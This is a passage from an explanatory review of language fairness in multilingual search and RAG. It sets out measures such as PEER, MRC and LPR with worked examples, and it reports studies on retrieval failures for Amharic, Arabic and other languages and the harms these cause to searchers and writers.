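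A preference for English is less justified, because a query in Arabic doesn't indicate that the searcher wants English pages or can read them.

Neither SHIFT nor LANGSAE was tested with real searchers. Kim and colleagues warn that users may be unable to understand or verify results in other languages, and suggest that systems consider offering translations or filters. Jang and colleagues suggest adjusting α to suit users' language preferences. Raising it for one language brought more of that language's relevant documents into the top 20, but raising it too far pushed out relevant documents in other languages. The adjustment also applies to the stored documents, so giving each searcher a different setting would require several indexes or an extra scoring step. A simpler option is to rank by meaning and let people choose which languages to see, since both methods already require a language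 label for every document.

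## Measures of language fairness in rankings

Because nDCG ignores the language of each document, researchers have proposed separate scores for language fairness. Some compare the rankings of documents in different languages, and others compare the results searchers get when they ask the same question in different languages.

### Equal ranks for equally relevant documents

PEER, or Probability of Equal Expected Rank, is a score from 0 to 1 for mixed-language rankings. Eugene Yang, Dawn Lawrie and two co-authors introduced it in 2024. Under PEER, a ranking is fair when documents equally relevant to a query have the same expected rank, whatever their language. PEER treats no language as disadvantaged, so ranking English documents too low reduces the score as much as ranking Yoruba documents too low.

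The calculation uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, a standard way to check whether several groups tend to have different ranks. For one query, take the N documents with the same relevance and number them 1 to N in the order the system ranked them. If language ℓ has n_ℓ of these documents and their average number is r̄_ℓ, the test statistic is:

H = 12 / ( N(N + 1) ) · Σ_ℓ n_ℓ · ( r̄_ℓ − (N + 1)/2 )²

The average of all the numbers is (N + 1)/2, so H is 0 when every language has the same average and grows as the averages move apart. A chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of languages, converts H into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of an H at least this large if language had no effect on rank.

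Where judges grade relevance on several levels, each level a has its own p-value and a weight w_a, and the weights add up to 1:

PEER(q) = Σ_a w_a · p_a

The final score is the average over all queries. HLTCOE, a language technology centre at Johns Hopkins University, publishes software for PEER. The software's example splits the weight equally between levels 1 and 3, gives none to irrelevant documents, and sets a rank cutoff of 20.

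Suppose a query has six equally relevant documents, three in English and three in Yoruba. If the English ones rank 1st, 2nd and 3rd and the Yoruba ones 4th, 5th and 6th, the average ranks are 2 and 5. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic H is then 12/42 · (3 · 1.5² + 3 · 1.5²) = 3.86, and p is about 0.05. If the languages alternate, with English at 1, 3 and 5 and Yoruba at 2, 4 and 6, the average ranks are 3 and 4, H is 0.43, and p is about 0.51.

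### Too few documents to judge

Alternating ranks look about as fair as a ranking can be, but they score only 0.51. The best possible order of these six documents, with English at 1, 4 and 5, scores 0.83. The scores also change with the number of relevant documents:

| Relevant documents per language | One language ranked entirely first | Languages alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
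| 3 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.63 |

With one document per language, PEER cannot distinguish between systems. An English document at rank 1 and a Yoruba document at rank 20 score 0.32, the same as if they were at ranks 1 and 2, because the test uses only their order and one of them has to come first.

The same problem affects larger parallel tests. If each language has exactly one relevant document, ranks cannot vary within a language, and H always equals the number of languages minus one. For the 12 languages of XQuAD, the score is about 0.44 for every query, however the system ranks the documents. PEER therefore cannot measure fairness on Belebele or XQuAD, two of the most common tests for language preference. It needs a collection such as NeuCLIR, where several documents in each language can be relevant to one topic.

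The p-values are also rough when there are few documents. Six documents, three in each language, can be arranged by language in 20 ways, and two of these put one language entirely first. The exact probability of this by chance is therefore 0.10, while the approximate p-value is about 0.05.

The measure also needs a rule for relevant documents that the system missed. One option is to give every document below the cutoff the same rank, one place past it. Wang and colleagues, who used PEER on rerankers, instead counted only the relevant documents that the system had retrieved. Suppose the English documents rank 1st, 2nd and 3rd, one Yoruba document ranks 4th, and the other two Yoruba documents are missing. The score is about 0.05 under the first rule and 0.18 under the second, which makes the system look fairer because it ignores the two missing Yoruba documents.

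### A p-value is not the chance that a system is fair

Probability of Equal Expected Rank is a p-value, calculated by assuming that language has no effect. Despite the name, a score of 0.51 therefore does not mean a 51% chance that the system treats both languages equally. A high score means only that the data are consistent with the assumption, which happens easily with two or three documents.

A perfectly neutral system also scores below 1. One that ordered the six documents in the example at random would have an average PEER of about 0.47 over many queries.

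This makes moderate scores hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured PEER on 1,000 held-out questions, which averaged about seven relevant passages in three languages. The BGE reranker scored 0.594 before they retrained it and 0.663 afterwards. Both scores are above 0.47, although the reranker clearly favoured English and the query's language on another set of questions. The six-document example differs from their data, but it suggests that a PEER of 0.6 is weak evidence of neutrality.

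PEER is also independent of the quality of the results. Before retraining, the Qwen3 reranker scored as fairer than BGE (PEER of 0.661 against 0.594) but ranked results worse (nDCG@5 of 0.370 against 0.467). Retraining raised Qwen3's nDCG@5 to 0.521 but its PEER only to 0.672.

### Results on news collections and the comparison with AWRF

PEER's inventors tested it on real systems with NeuCLIR and with a collection from CLEF, a long-running European series of search evaluations. The scores agreed with what earlier analyses had found about language preference. *Language Bias in Multilingual Information Retrieval* (Yang, Jiang and Baldwin, 2024) summarises those analyses as finding that documents in high-resource languages tend to rank higher, especially in systems built on multilingual pre-trained models. This agreement shows that PEER can detect a strong preference, but it is weaker evidence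 that PEER can detect small differences between systems.

The paper that introduced PEER compares it with an older measure, Attention Weighted Ranked Fairness (AWRF). AWRF weights each position in a ranking by the attention it is likely to get, adds up the weights for each language, and compares the shares with a target. With the position weights of nDCG, a list with two English documents followed by two Yoruba ones gives English 64% of the attention and Yoruba 36%, which would miss a target of an even split.

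AWRF had a correlation of 0.93 with the systems' recall, so it added little information about fairness beyond what recall already provided.

It is also difficult to set a target for what share of attention each language should get. In the European Parliament collection described below, 28% of the speeches are in English and 0.16% are in Irish. An equal split among 24 languages would give Irish about 4% of the attention, but most queries would not have enough relevant Irish speeches to fill that share. A target based on each language's share of the collection would avoid this problem, but would treat 0.16% of the attention as fair for Irish. PEER avoids setting a target by comparing only existing documents that are equally relevant.

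### The same question in 24 languages

PEER evaluates the ranking for a given query. Mean rank correlation (MRC) instead compares the rankings people get when they ask the same question in different languages and search the same documents. Under this measure, those rankings should be the same.

MRC measures agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n documents that appear in both lists, with d the difference between a document's two ranks, it is:

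ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

If an English query returns documents A, B, C, D, E and the Maltese version returns A, C, B, D, E, two documents have moved by one place. The correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For query i, the consistency of language a is its average correlation with the other L − 1 languages, and MRC averages this over all N queries:

MRC(a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/(L − 1)) · Σ_{b≠a} ρ( R(i,a), R(i,b) )

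R(i,a) is the ranking for query i written in language a, usually cut to the top five or ten results. MRC needs no relevance labels, so it is easy to compute for languages that have few.

However, top-five lists often contain different documents, and the definition by Yang and colleagues does not specify how to compare them. In *MIMO*, Jang and colleagues calculate the correlation over all documents that appear in either list. If documents missing from a list tie for last place, two lists that share only their first two documents have a correlation of 0.28. Two lists that share nothing have a correlation of −0.86, because each list's documents tie for last place in the other. Other rules give other values, so MRC scores from different studies are not comparable.

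Yang and colleagues tested MRC on MultiEuP-v2, a collection of European Parliament debates. The queries are debate titles, which the EU publishes in all 24 official languages, and the documents are individual speeches in the language the speaker used. A speech is relevant to a title if it belongs to that debate. Unlike Belebele's documents, the speeches are not translations, and unlike MIRACL, the collection uses the same documents for queries in every language. The test set has 100 titles in each language and 2,589 speeches.

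The researchers tested BM25 and two versions of mDPR, one built on mBERT and the other on XLM-R. They trained both versions on other debates, with queries and speeches in many languages. The table gives MRR@100 and MRC@5, both multiplied by 100, so MRC runs from −100 to 100. The added training losses are explained below.

| System | MRR, average of 24 languages | MRR, English | MRR, Maltese | MRR, Irish | MRC, average of 24 languages |
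|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.1 | 87.6 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| mBERT, search loss only | 35.6 | 42.8 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| mBERT, with MSE | 24.0 | 29.1 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| mBERT, with LaKDA | 40.0 | 46.5 | 28.1 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| XLM-R, search loss only | 46.5 | 47.6 | 40.6 | 30.0 | 11.7 |
| XLM-R, with MSE | 48.2 | 48.4 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| XLM-R, with LaKDA | 61.0 | 70.0 | 34.9 | 30.8 | 15.9 |

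BM25 has almost no consistency across languages, because it returns mostly speeches in the language of the query. This also explains its very high English score, because English has the most speeches and an English title therefore usually retrieves a relevant one. BM25's MRC of 0.6 is close to zero rather than strongly negative, so Yang and colleagues probably did not use the rule that puts missing documents in last place.

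Yang and colleagues class Maltese and Irish as low-resource because XLM-R's training collection has less than 0.5 GiB of each. These two languages have the lowest MRR in all three systems trained without an added loss. They also have the lowest consistency with XLM-R, at 0.2 for Maltese and 7.4 for Irish. With mBERT, Irish has the lowest consistency (5.3), followed by Hungarian (7.3) and Maltese (10.2). Queries in related languages, such as two Germanic or two Slavic ones, tend to produce more similar rankings.

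The number of speeches does not explain the poor Maltese results. The full collection has 243 speeches in Maltese and 88 in Estonian, but Estonian queries score higher with both versions of mDPR. Queries can also retrieve speeches in any language, so a shortage of Maltese speeches should matter less than a poor representation of Maltese queries.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the rankings more consistent. Their method adds a second loss, language KL-divergence alignment (LaKDA), to ordinary search training. During training, the model scores the same batch of M documents for a query in language a and for its version in language b. A softmax turns each set of scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

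p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other:

L_LaKDA = Σ_j p_j(b) · log( p_j(b) / p_j(a) )

Suppose three documents score 2, 1 and 0 for an English query and 1, 2 and 0 for its Maltese version. These scores become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for English and 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 for Maltese, and the LaKDA loss is 0.42. It would be 0 if the scores were the same in both languages. The total loss is (1 − α) times the ordinary search loss plus α times the LaKDA loss, with α set to 0.5.

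The search loss is necessary because LaKDA does not depend on which documents are relevant. If the same wrong document ranks first for both queries and the scores are the same, LaKDA is still 0.

With XLM-R, LaKDA raised the average MRR from 46.5 to 61.0 and MRC from 11.7 to 15.9. The paper's table gives the MRR gain as 31.2%, which matches the scores, but its text gives 16.6%. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (Yang, Jiang and Baldwin, 2025), a later version of the paper, repeats both figures.

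With mBERT, LaKDA also raised average MRR and MRC, but Recall@100 fell from 87.0 to 77.6. The recall figures need some caution. All are multiples of 1/94, which suggests that recall here means the share of queries with at least one relevant speech in the top 100. If so, MRR@100 cannot be higher than recall, yet BM25's English MRR is 87.6 and its English recall is 77.7.

The MIMO study retested LaKDA against stronger training methods. On six mixed-language tests, XLM-R large averaged an nDCG@20 (on a 100-point scale) of 53.0 with LaKDA and 53.2 with ordinary contrastive training on queries and passages in different languages. With mmBERT, both methods averaged 51.3. Contrastive training on same-language pairs reached only about 31 with either model. Cross-language training pairs can therefore provide much of LaKDA's benefit without a special fairness loss. MIMO scored 60.7 with XLM-R large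 and produced more consistent rankings than LaKDA in all 14 languages tested, although its training does not target consistency directly.

### Agreement is not quality

The MSE rows of the table come from a simpler method, which penalises the squared difference between the vectors of a query and its translation. With mBERT, this raised MRC from 13.1 to 13.8, but MRR fell from 35.6 to 24.0, with drops in all 24 languages, including Irish and Maltese. The system's fairness score improved, but nobody using it would have got better results, which is the usual moral objection to levelling down.

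A likely reason is that the model can bring a query and its translation closer together by making all queries more alike. The vectors are then similar across languages but no longer distinguish well between debates. LaKDA has less of this problem because it compares the scores of documents for each query.

Measuring the quality gap between languages would not have caught the failure. English was 28.3 points ahead of Irish in MRR with mBERT and the search loss alone, but only 16.9 points ahead with MSE, because MRR fell more for English than for Irish.

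The successful LaKDA run on XLM-R shows the opposite problem, in which higher averages hide a wider gap between languages and a loss for one of them. Average MRC and average MRR both rose, but English gained 22.4 points of MRR and Irish only 0.8, so the gap between them grew from 17.6 to 39.2 points. Maltese became more consistent, with its MRC rising from 0.2 to 6.7, but its MRR fell from 40.6 to 34.9, the only decline among the 24 languages.

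In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained XLM-R with LaKDA for Maltese and Irish, using no queries in that language, queries translated from English by Google Translate, or the official queries.

| Training queries | Maltese MRR | Maltese MRC | Irish MRR | Irish MRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the language | 21.2 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| Machine-translated | 36.2 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 1.4 |
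| Official | 34.9 | 6.7 | 30.8 | 6.2 |

Machine-translated queries improved Maltese search by 15 points, but its consistency score fell. Official queries gave much better consistency in both languages, but almost the same search quality as translated ones. With only 100 test queries, the 1.3-point difference between the two Maltese MRR scores could easily be due to chance.

### Preferring the searcher's own language

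PEER and MRC both count a preference for the query's language as a fault, even when it puts first the version that the searcher can read. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this preference occurs. Its Language Preference Rate (LPR) is the share of queries for which the version of the right passage in the query's language scores higher than all the other translations.

Lang-nDCG adapts nDCG by giving the right passage in the query's language a grade of 3, its translations a grade of 2, and everything else 0. A grade g contributes 2^g − 1 before the rank discount, so these grades are worth 7, 3 and 0. Suppose the right passage exists in Chinese and English, and a Chinese query returns the English version first and the Chinese one second. Ordinary nDCG is 1 because both versions count as equally relevant. Lang-nDCG is (3 + 7/1.585) / (7 + 3/1.585) = 0.83.

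The team tested 33 search models. The table gives results for five of them on XQuAD, where every passage exists in 12 languages. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | nDCG@20 | Lang-nDCG@20 | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 90.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 91.1 | 76.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 85.9 | 64.4 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 75.6 | 99.9 |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 37.8 | 98.8 |

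A system that ignored language would pick the version in the query's language about one time in 12, for an LPR of 8.3. All five models in the table score far above that, so even the weakest preference is strong. Across the 33 models, LPR and nDCG were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.32 and −0.42 on the three test collections. Models that were better at finding the right content in every language tended to rank the version in the searcher's language first less often.

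A poor model can also have a high LPR. On Belebele, BM25 had the highest LPR, at 89.8, but for 43.7% of queries its top result was a wrong passage in the right language. LPR does not count these failures because it compares only versions of the right passage.

LPR also varies by language within one model. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the version in the query's language first for 53% of English queries, 64% of German ones and 97% of Greek ones. Someone searching in English was therefore more likely than someone searching in Greek to get a translation first, the opposite of what a general preference for English would produce.

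Jang and colleagues warn that LPR should not be a goal in itself. Bilingual searchers may be happy with either version, and on some subjects the best documents are in another language. The team took the assumption that searchers prefer their own language from earlier studies and did no user testing.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
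| Do equally relevant documents rank equally high in every language? | PEER | several relevant documents per language |
| Does each language get a chosen share of attention? | AWRF | a target share for each language |
| How many relevant documents in other languages reach the top? | Target-Languages Recall, from Jang and colleagues' SHIFT study | relevance labels in several languages |
| Does the same question get the same ranking in every language? | MRC | translated queries, no relevance labels |
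| Does the searcher's own version come first? | LPR, Lang-nDCG | translated documents |
| Are the results good for searchers in each language? | nDCG or MRR, by query language | the same documents and equivalent queries, or an in-language reference |

The first three questions concern the people who write and publish documents, and the last three concern searchers. A system can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a search engine could translate every query perfectly into English and then rank all relevant English documents above all others. Searchers in every language would get the same list, so MRC would be perfect. But PEER would be close to 0 if there were enough relevant documents, and a page written in Maltese by a historian would rank below every relevant English document, whichever language people searched in.

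A second engine ranks documents in the query's language first and is equally good in all languages. Its LPR is 100%, but its PEER and MRC are low. If searchers read only one language, this engine may still serve them better than the first, which gives them pages they cannot read.

A third engine ignores language. It has a perfect MRC and a low LPR, and its PEER averages about 0.5 if the order of equally relevant documents is random. MRC and LPR would be the same whether the three engines found every relevant document or applied the same language rules to poor results.

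## What poor retrieval costs users

When a search system ranks the right document too low, the person searching may give up, try other words or another language, or rely on an unsuitable result. In RAG, the language model may write an answer from the wrong passages, and the user may not notice.

Besides poor ranking, users can get bad results because nobody has published a page that answers their question, or because the platform has failed to remove harmful material. Improving the embedding model does not add missing pages or remove harmful ones from the platform.

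### Changing what the model can search

In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) gave the same language model different passages. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on MKQA's translated questions. The score is the percentage of three-character sequences in the right answer that also appear in the model's answer. The researchers classified languages as high- or low-resource by their share of Common Crawl and the size of their Wikipedia.

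| What GPT-4o received | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 55.5 | 30.3 |
| Passages from the Wikipedia in the question's language | 60.5 | 38.0 |
| Passages from English Wikipedia, found with a translated question | 61.1 | 38.3 |
| Passages from the Wikipedias in all the test's languages | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Passages from all the languages, translated into English | 66.6 | 47.9 |

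Searching in all the languages, instead of only the language of the question, added 7.4 points in the low-resource group and 3.2 in the high-resource group. Missing content is a likely reason, since the collection has 41.5 million documents in English and only 876,000 in Thai.

Searching English Wikipedia with a translated question worked no better than searching in the original language, so translation errors probably also make results much worse. Google Translate turned a Spanish question about a set of Mozart variations into one about "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the system fetched articles on Peter Pan and "Jingle Bells".

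The gains within each column are more reliable than the gap between the columns. Three-character matching penalises names with several accepted spellings, which probably lowers scores in languages that transliterate foreign names.

An answer can also be wrong even when the search succeeds. Asked in Korean who made the song "Barbie Girl", Meta's Llama 3 8B credited Mozart and some unnamed pop producers, although the second of the five retrieved passages, in English, named the group Aqua. It answered correctly when given English translations of the passages, and GPT-4o answered correctly without translation.

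Two other experiments suggest that models understand foreign-language passages fairly well and have more trouble writing the answer, at least in the ten languages tested, all of which have plenty of text. When Jang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, non-English questions with the right passage in English, its accuracy fell substantially and it answered in the wrong language more often. But *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the passage's language mattered little on multiple-choice questions, where the model only picks a letter. On Korean questions, a Llama model scored 39.3% with no passage, 47.1% with a Korean passage and 47.7% with one in another language.

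### Changing only the search model

*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest test of retrieval. The test used two United Arab Emirates government websites, one on laws and one on travel, that publish every document in Arabic and English. The researchers kept one language version of each document at random, then used software to generate about 3,600 questions, half in each language. Every question had an answer in the collection, so missing content cannot explain a failure.

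The team changed the embedding model and kept the same reranker and the same language model.

| Test | Embedding model | Right passage in top 20 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | BGE-M3 | 82% | 60% |
| Law | multilingual-e5-large | 67% | 50% |
| Travel | BGE-M3 | 89% | 80% |
| Travel | multilingual-e5-large | 76% | 68% |

On the law questions, a 15-point drop in retrieval cost 10 points of answer accuracy. On the travel questions, a 13-point drop cost 12.

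The language model got only about 10% of the law questions right when the top 20 passages did not include the answer, compared with 27% when it received no passages. Wrong passages may therefore be worse than none, although the questions the search fails on may also be harder to answer. The prompt also told the model to rely only on the passages. Replies that the passages did not contain the answer counted as errors, so the other 90% of answers were not all false statements.

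Amiraz and colleagues report 79% accuracy when the search succeeded, but the overall accuracy of 60% implies about 71%. The 79% figure matches their result for questions where the right passage also survived reranking.

Arabic speakers were not worse off overall. The table shows the law results with BGE-M3.

| Question | Document with the answer | Right passage in top 20 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
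| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% |

A bilingual person who distrusts Arabic search might switch to English. On this test, switching would have lowered average accuracy from about 68% to 49%, because English questions often missed laws available only in Arabic. With multilingual-e5-large, accuracy fell sharply when the question and document were in different languages, to 38% for Arabic questions about English documents and 22% for English questions about Arabic documents.

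Amiraz and colleagues traced these losses to ranking Arabic and English passages in one list. When they restricted the search to the language of the right document, the gaps nearly disappeared. A system cannot identify that language in advance, but fetching ten passages from each language raised the share of successful searches by 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for multilingual-e5-large. The study covers one pair of languages, both with plenty of text, so its figures may not hold for Amharic.

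Wang and colleagues changed a later step, reranking. With passages chosen by the BGE reranker, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.4 in Thai, 32.7 in Arabic and 70.1 in English on the same three-character measure. With passages from whichever language led to the best answer, it scored 44.1, 53.6 and 79.3. The higher scores are an upper limit, because the team picked the best of several answers after comparing them with the correct one. Their retrained rerankers raised scores by only one or two points, so poor reranking probably lowers scores by much less than the upper limit suggests.

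### Searching YouTube in Amharic

Nigatu and Raji (2024), in *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women aged 18 to 30, all students or graduates. Eight complained about searching YouTube in Amharic, describing unrelated results and a lot of scrolling. Some could find a video only if they knew its exact title and spelling, and one said a missing space could spoil a search. Another accepted autocomplete suggestions even when she would have spelled the words differently. All but one had received results in unrelated languages, such as Russian, Hindi or Turkish. These complaints fit the spelling and word-matching problems that researchers measure in Amharic search.

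The women also came across sexual videos while looking for films, music and religious songs. Nigatu and Raji ran 31 harmless queries in Ge'ez script and 31 in Latin letters and examined the top 50 results for each. Sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules appeared for 17 of the Ge'ez queries and 19 of the Latin ones. The name of a children's show returned 12 of these videos, the most of any Ge'ez query.

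These figures do not measure how common the problem is, and Nigatu and Raji make no claim about that. Some of the queries came from tags on the offending videos, which makes such videos more likely to appear, and the study did not compare the results with those in English or any other language.

Retrieval failure explains only part of what they found. Some uploaders had filled video descriptions with the names of popular shows and celebrities, so a search engine that matched Amharic words perfectly could still have returned these videos. Others put a harmless English description next to an explicit Amharic one, or called themselves doctors. YouTube's moderation had missed these videos, and only two of the women said reporting a video had led to its removal. Google has reported that 89.2% of YouTube's human moderators work in English, but that count covers only the EU's official languages,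 so it doesn't show how many can read Amharic.

Harmful results also appear in languages with a lot of text, such as Arabic. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) applied a classifier to more than 350,000 videos and reported that 30% of search results were Arabic videos targeting religious minorities. That share depends on the classifier and on which searches the researchers ran.

### Health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya

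In *Into the Void* (2025), Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues searched YouTube for 35 health conditions, using 219 queries in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya, a related language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. They also collected 397 TikTok videos. The table shows some of the bad results and the causes the researchers suggest.

| Search | Results | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, in Amharic | videos about blood pressure | the Amharic terms are similar ("blood decline" and "blood pressure") |
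| HPV, a virus that can cause cancer | videos about computer viruses and acid reflux | the search engine handles borrowed medical terms badly |
| Cure for syphilis, in Amharic | Arabic and English videos | little Amharic content on a taboo subject |
| Breast cancer cure | Amharic videos about foods that supposedly kill cancer | creators post unverified remedies |
| Meningitis | a video about the evil eye | the uploader used popular names as hashtags |

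The anaemia result is the clearest retrieval failure, because the system confused two conditions with similar names. The syphilis result may be due to missing content, but Nigatu and colleagues examined only the top results. A good Amharic video may have been further down the list, in which case the cause would be poor ranking. The researchers also do not report what share of searches went wrong.

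Even results on the right subject could be hard to trust. Of the 50 most-viewed videos the team examined in detail, only two cited sources, and neither platform had verified any of the creators as a medical source. YouTube's standard verification process is open to health workers in about ten countries, none of them in Africa. One Amharic search for anxiety medication returned a prayer video with 1.8 million views.

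Researchers call a subject with few or no reliable search results a data void, and people who want to mislead others can easily fill it. Nigatu and colleagues add the term "data horizon" for the earlier stage, when results are already poor but nobody has manipulated them.

### When no good page exists

*Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (2025) points out that online health information differs greatly between languages. Language models trained on web text are likely to reproduce those differences. Writing or translating pages would fill these gaps, but improving search ranking would not.

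Users may not find a page that exists if its language is mislabelled. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornographic or nonsensical, and for many low-resource languages around 95% of it carries the wrong language label. A search engine that filters by language could therefore exclude a good Tigrinya page that its software has labelled as Amharic, and the searcher would see the same results as if the page did not exist.

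A benchmark such as MIRACL reveals little about missing content, because its builders dropped the questions that had no answer in the collection.

### Sources in AI answers

People now do much of their searching through chatbots and AI summaries. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in June and July 2026: how doctors diagnose depression, what crisis resources are available for suicidal thoughts, and which sources are trustworthy. Native speakers translated the questions into six languages, including Twi, which is spoken in Ghana.

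ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi. It cited no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese answers. Google cited none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language. The amount of text in a language cannot be the only cause of these gaps, since Japanese has plenty and Perplexity cited similar numbers of sources in every language.

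Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, to three questions asked ten times each, so a single question could account for most of the failures. Nguyen and colleagues also judged the language of the sources by their web addresses. By that measure, 46.2% of the sources for Spanish questions and 37.6% of those for Twi questions suited the language of the question.

An answer without sources is harder to check, which could have serious consequences for someone in crisis, especially if the answer lists phone numbers for another country. But the study measured citations, not correctness, so it does not show that people who asked in Twi got worse advice.

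### From benchmark scores to people

Very little evidence links benchmark scores to effects on users. The interviews and audits record bad experiences on commercial platforms but do not score the search models behind them. The RAG experiments measure answers but not what users do with them. Alemneh and colleagues infer that RAG systems "may inherit" the weakness they measured in Amharic search, but their study did not generate answers or test users.

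In AfrIFact, finding evidence is one step in checking health claims. The embedding model multilingual-e5-large had a Recall@3 of 0.82 in English and an average of 0.45 across the ten African languages. Azime and colleagues then tested language models as fact-checkers using evidence that annotators had marked, so the results do not show how many wrong verdicts the missed evidence would cause.

An experiment could measure how poor retrieval affects users by giving Amharic speakers the same tasks with two search systems and counting how many they complete. Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell how much a difference in benchmark scores matters to users, because that depends on how people or software use the results. Suppose a RAG system passes its top five passages to a language model. If the right passage drops from first place to fifth, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.2, but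 the model still receives it. If it drops from fifth to sixth, its reciprocal rank falls only from 0.2 to 0.17, but the model no longer receives it. A person who opens only the first result would miss the passage after the first drop, and the second drop would make no difference to them.

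## Whether the gaps amount to a fairness harm

Worse search results can waste people's time, leave their questions unanswered or reduce the audience for what they publish, but these losses are not always unjust. To call a gap between languages unfair, one has to explain what people lose, who loses it and whether anyone could reasonably have prevented it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviours were harmful, to whom or why. Thirty of the papers gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

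### Allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced machine-learning researchers to the distinction between allocative and representational harm in 2017. As Blodgett and her co-authors define the terms, allocative harm arises when an automated system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

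Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some groups than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, lists three forms: a feeling of alienation, extra work to get the same result, and loss of the product's benefits. One of its examples is speech recognition software with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

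Blodgett and colleagues count differences in performance between groups as a representational harm, while the 2022 review puts them in a separate category. The review's examples of affected groups are defined by disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race, but not language.

All three kinds can occur in search, for searchers and for writers:

| Kind of harm | Searchers | Writers and publishers |
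|---|---|---|
| Allocative | a search about a legal right misses the page that explains it | relevant pages lose readers, and any income they bring |
| Representational | harmless queries in a language return sexual videos | pages in a language hardly appear, as if nobody wrote in it |
| Quality-of-service | people have to guess spellings or switch languages | a newspaper's own site search works badly in its language |

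For searchers, the gaps are mostly a quality-of-service harm. The Amharic speakers who needed a video's exact title and spelling to find it had to do extra work that English speakers rarely do.

Allocative harm is harder to establish. The 2022 review ties it to areas that affect material well-being, such as housing, work and health care. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) includes unequal access to information that people need to take part in society. By either definition, failing to find out about a benefit could be an allocative harm, but failing to find a song is not. Nobody has shown how often poor ranking leads to such harm. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers they read named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocative one, and that many of these papers never measured the allocative harm. A study makes the same mistake if it infers worse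 health from a lower nDCG without measuring health.

Writers can also be harmed when irrelevant pages in their language rank too high. Yang, Jänich and colleagues (2024), who introduced PEER in *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval*, suggest that someone who keeps seeing irrelevant documents in one language may come to distrust that language and ignore everything in it. They did not test this on readers. If they are right, filling the top of a list with unrelated Yoruba passages does not help Yoruba writers.

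### Why a language gap might be unfair

People who search for medieval recipes may get worse results than people who search for football scores, and few would call that unjust. Gaps between languages are different for several reasons.

One reason to consider the gaps a fairness harm is that language closely tracks ethnicity and nationality. If search works badly in Yoruba, nearly everyone affected is Yoruba. Blodgett and colleagues cite sociolinguistic research showing that beliefs about a language often turn into beliefs about the people who speak it. European colonisers, for example, portrayed the languages of non-white people as deficient and used this to justify their rule. A search engine that works well only in prestigious languages may reinforce such beliefs, although no study of search has measured this.

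Language is also linked to class. Most secondary and higher education in Ethiopia is in English, so the Amharic speakers who can search in English instead tend to be those with more schooling. Poor Amharic search is therefore worst for the people who already have the fewest other sources of information.

People don't choose their first language, and learning another well enough to read medical advice takes years. American courts have nonetheless held that language, unlike race or national origin, is not an immutable characteristic. An adult can in principle learn English, but that is little help to someone who needs an answer today.

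The most ambitious argument appeals to human rights. Zhang and colleagues open their description of MIRACL by calling access to information a fundamental human right. They cite Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", and describe search as an important technology for protecting that right. They could also have cited Article 2, which grants the Declaration's rights to everyone without distinction of language.

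This argument does not by itself establish a duty to rank Amharic pages well. The Declaration is not a binding treaty and was written with governments in mind. The freedom to seek information mainly protects against interference, such as a government blocking Amharic websites, and a company with a poor Amharic model does not interfere in that way. The duty needs a further premise, perhaps that people now depend on search engines so heavily that those who get poor results cannot really use the right. That premise is plausible for health or legal information but much weaker for entertainment.

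### Scarce data and blame

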